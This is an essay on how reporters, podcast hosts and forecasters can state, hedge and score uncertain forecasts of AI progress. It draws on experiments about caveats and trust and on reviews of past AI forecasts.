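Listeners can follow the dates more easily from early to late, but that order puts 2027 first, and a headline writer may turn it into "AI could replace programmers by 2027". A speaker worried about that could begin with 2029, the 50% date. The forecaster's exact figure for 2029 is 52%, but stating it would suggest a precision that nobody has. Three pairs of numbers are a lot to take in by ear, and nobody appears to have tested how many of them listeners remember.

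### What hosts and reporters can add

If the guest has not named a milestone, the host can ask for one. The journalist Kevin Roose worded his with unusual care in a prediction quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, writing that one or more AI companies "will claim" to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. People can check whether a company has made that claim without agreeing on what AGI is. Jensen Huang's announcement that an OpenAI model had achieved AGI would not count, because his company, Nvidia, did not create the model.

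Headlines have room for conditions. "Even odds AI can replace coders by 2029 if no slowdown, forecaster says" includes the milestone, chance, date and condition in 13 words. Journalists are not always the ones who remove hedges. Poynter (2022) describes a University of Michigan study that compared news articles with hundreds of thousands of paper abstracts and found that the news articles stated findings with less certainty. But a stock hedge may tell readers little. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* warns that phrases such as "a single study showed" can still make a result sound too certain, because they don't specify what is unknown about it.

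A link to the full passage lets readers check the report. For a podcast, the link should start before the host's question, since the question often contains the definition. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that a blog post by the Forecasting Research Institute left out nuances in the institute's own full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasting and was defending it against claims about AI, but readers could check the complaint themselves because the full report was public. A link can't replace a hedge in the text, though, because many readers won't open it, as Wintle and colleagues found with their linked glossary.

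A speaker's past forecasts are useful if the reporter doesn't pick only the embarrassing ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by early September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures include Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human and Amodei's about code, although whether Amodei's failed depends on whose code he meant. People remember loud predictions partly because they failed, so a list of them is likely to make forecasters look bad.

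Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing a fixed list of predictions. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine, which the report will grade next year. One, which should be easy to check, is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents.

### Whether hedging costs trust

Speakers may leave out hedges because they fear doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether expressing doubt lowers trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and some read that the estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

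| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a range caused a small drop in trust in the number, 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The comparison favors ranges a little, because this verbal hedge did not tell readers how wrong the estimate might be, though the vague hedges that forecasters use in interviews often don't either.

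In an experiment on the BBC website, readers saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or the same estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%" in brackets. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but didn't trust the figure or the statisticians any less. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were men, and all had chosen to click on a survey, so they may not be typical even of BBC readers.

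All these figures described the present or the past. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. But people already expect forecasts to be uncertain, so a range might surprise them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 participants that used Covid-19 statistics, a far more frightening subject than unemployment. Again, a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

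The type of uncertainty reported matters more than whether any is reported. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. Ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects on belief, credibility and willingness to follow advice. These findings are slightly more positive than van der Bles and colleagues' pooled results, but both suggest that any harm from ranges and probabilities is minor. Most of the harmful effects in the review came from showing that scientists disagreed, which never had a positive effect.

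AI podcasts often present uncertainty by inviting two guests to argue. A debate may be the best way to find out why forecasts differ, but listeners could come away thinking that nobody knows anything. The host can reduce that risk by establishing how much of the disagreement comes from the guests forecasting different milestones or assuming different conditions.

### Whether hedging costs attention

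*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people read shortened press releases presented as news stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, and others with a specific caveat that also explained why. In the first experiment, 164 people rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Interest changed by less than half a point.

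A further experiment checked that people were using the interest scale properly. Stories on more appealing topics scored about 10 points higher for interest, while caveats again made almost no difference. Bott and colleagues also tried caveats that made no sense, such as a "limitation" that testosterone had activated an additional part of the brain. Even these lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points. This is reassuring for forecasters with complicated models, but it also means speakers can sound careful without saying anything meaningful.

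To find out how editors might treat hedged press releases, the researchers gave 29 journalism students 40 minutes in a mock newsroom to assess 16 releases on health. Neither a caveat nor a softer headline, such as "Extra testosterone may reduce empathy" instead of "reduces", significantly affected which releases the students thought deserved a story. The students gave 323 reasons for their decisions about releases with caveats, and only 17 were about the caveat.

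This experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The students made 464 decisions, about half of them on releases with caveats. If the decisions were independent and the students accepted about half the releases, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 232) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. Students may also be more patient with caveats than editors on a deadline. Real newsrooms do not seem to punish them, however. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added journals' press releases to their earlier university ones and again found no clear sign that caveats reduced coverage.

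Bott and colleagues paid their online participants to read each story to the end. Someone scrolling through a feed chooses what to watch in a second or two, and might well pick "programmers are basically done" over a forecast with three dates. The evidence for hedging is therefore much stronger for articles and press releases than for clips.

### A hedge can bury a warning

A caveat that makes researchers seem 14 points less confident is useful when their claim is poorly supported, but it does harm when it weakens a sound warning. If Christiano had told his Toronto audience that forecasting was difficult and more research was needed, that would have been true, but some people would have stopped worrying.

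The best hedges state the size of the danger. "About a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year" is hedged and still alarming, because people don't accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe in other parts of life. Numbers can also strengthen a warning. Budescu's participants consistently took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people who say "very likely" and mean 95% are probably understating their case. Speakers can also put the danger first, as Christiano did, and explain the doubts afterwards, as long as they state the number and condition along with the danger.

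### Escaping blame and waiting

Hedges can protect a forecaster as well as inform an audience. Nobody can show that "AGI could arrive by 2030" was wrong. Probabilities are easier to hold someone to, provided there are enough of them. A common method scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One who says 90% and is right nine times out of ten averages

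0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

so endless fence-sitting earns a poor score. The method says little about a single AGI forecast, which is another reason to ask forecasters for predictions that come due within a year.

Forecasters can excuse a failed forecast more easily with a condition than with a probability. Suppose a forecaster says that AI will be able to replace programmers by 2029 unless somebody slows progress down. If it can't, the forecaster can point to a delayed model release or a new safety law as the slowdown. The host should therefore ask at the time of the forecast what would count as a slowdown.

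Audiences may also treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Gustafson and Rice cite research suggesting that uncertainty can help people justify not changing their behavior, but also research in which openness about uncertain threats increased trust and willingness to act. People can be uncertain about an outcome and still know what they want to do. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* gives the example of a patient in chronic pain who learns that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of helping, and is quite certain about wanting it.

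The same applies to preparing for AI. If it costs a city $1 million to prepare and $10 million to be caught unprepared, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. The invented forecaster's 25% for 2027 is well above that. But people may not reason this way. In the study of rain forecasts, they said they would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain was above about 50%. Getting wet is much less serious than losing a career, but a reporter who gives a 25% chance should probably also explain why it could be worth acting on.

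### What if the bold version is closer to the truth?

Todd's scoring of forecasts raises the more awkward problem that a retelling may leave audiences better informed by dropping forecasters' doubts and moving their dates earlier, if those dates have mostly been too late. Todd suggests that anyone who expected AI company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

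The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027, but it happened in September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by that September.

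Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results, such as 40% for FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters were 20 points too low. Epoch AI also called the 60% forecast for a computer-use test fairly close to the result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey of AI researchers about six years later and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The tendency to underestimate the pace of progress may therefore be mostly limited to the last two years.

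Hedges also protect against this kind of error, because they cover early dates as well as late ones. A reporter who wrote only "2054" for the mathematics forecast would have dropped whatever chance the researchers gave to the 2020s, just as Fortune's "at least a decade" dropped the early half of Karpathy's estimate. Todd did best on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. That forecast was six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and it seems on track. But keeping every hedge would not have made the 7% forecast more accurate.

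Reporters who move a forecast's dates earlier to correct for forecasters' tendency to predict dates that are too late are making their own forecast and attributing it to someone else. They could instead give the original dates and add that similar forecasts have recently been too late, so the audience can decide how much to adjust.

That addition also needs to name a milestone. Forecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability and its revenue. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic passed the combined $90 billion a year that superforecasters had expected by December. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and so far they have been right.
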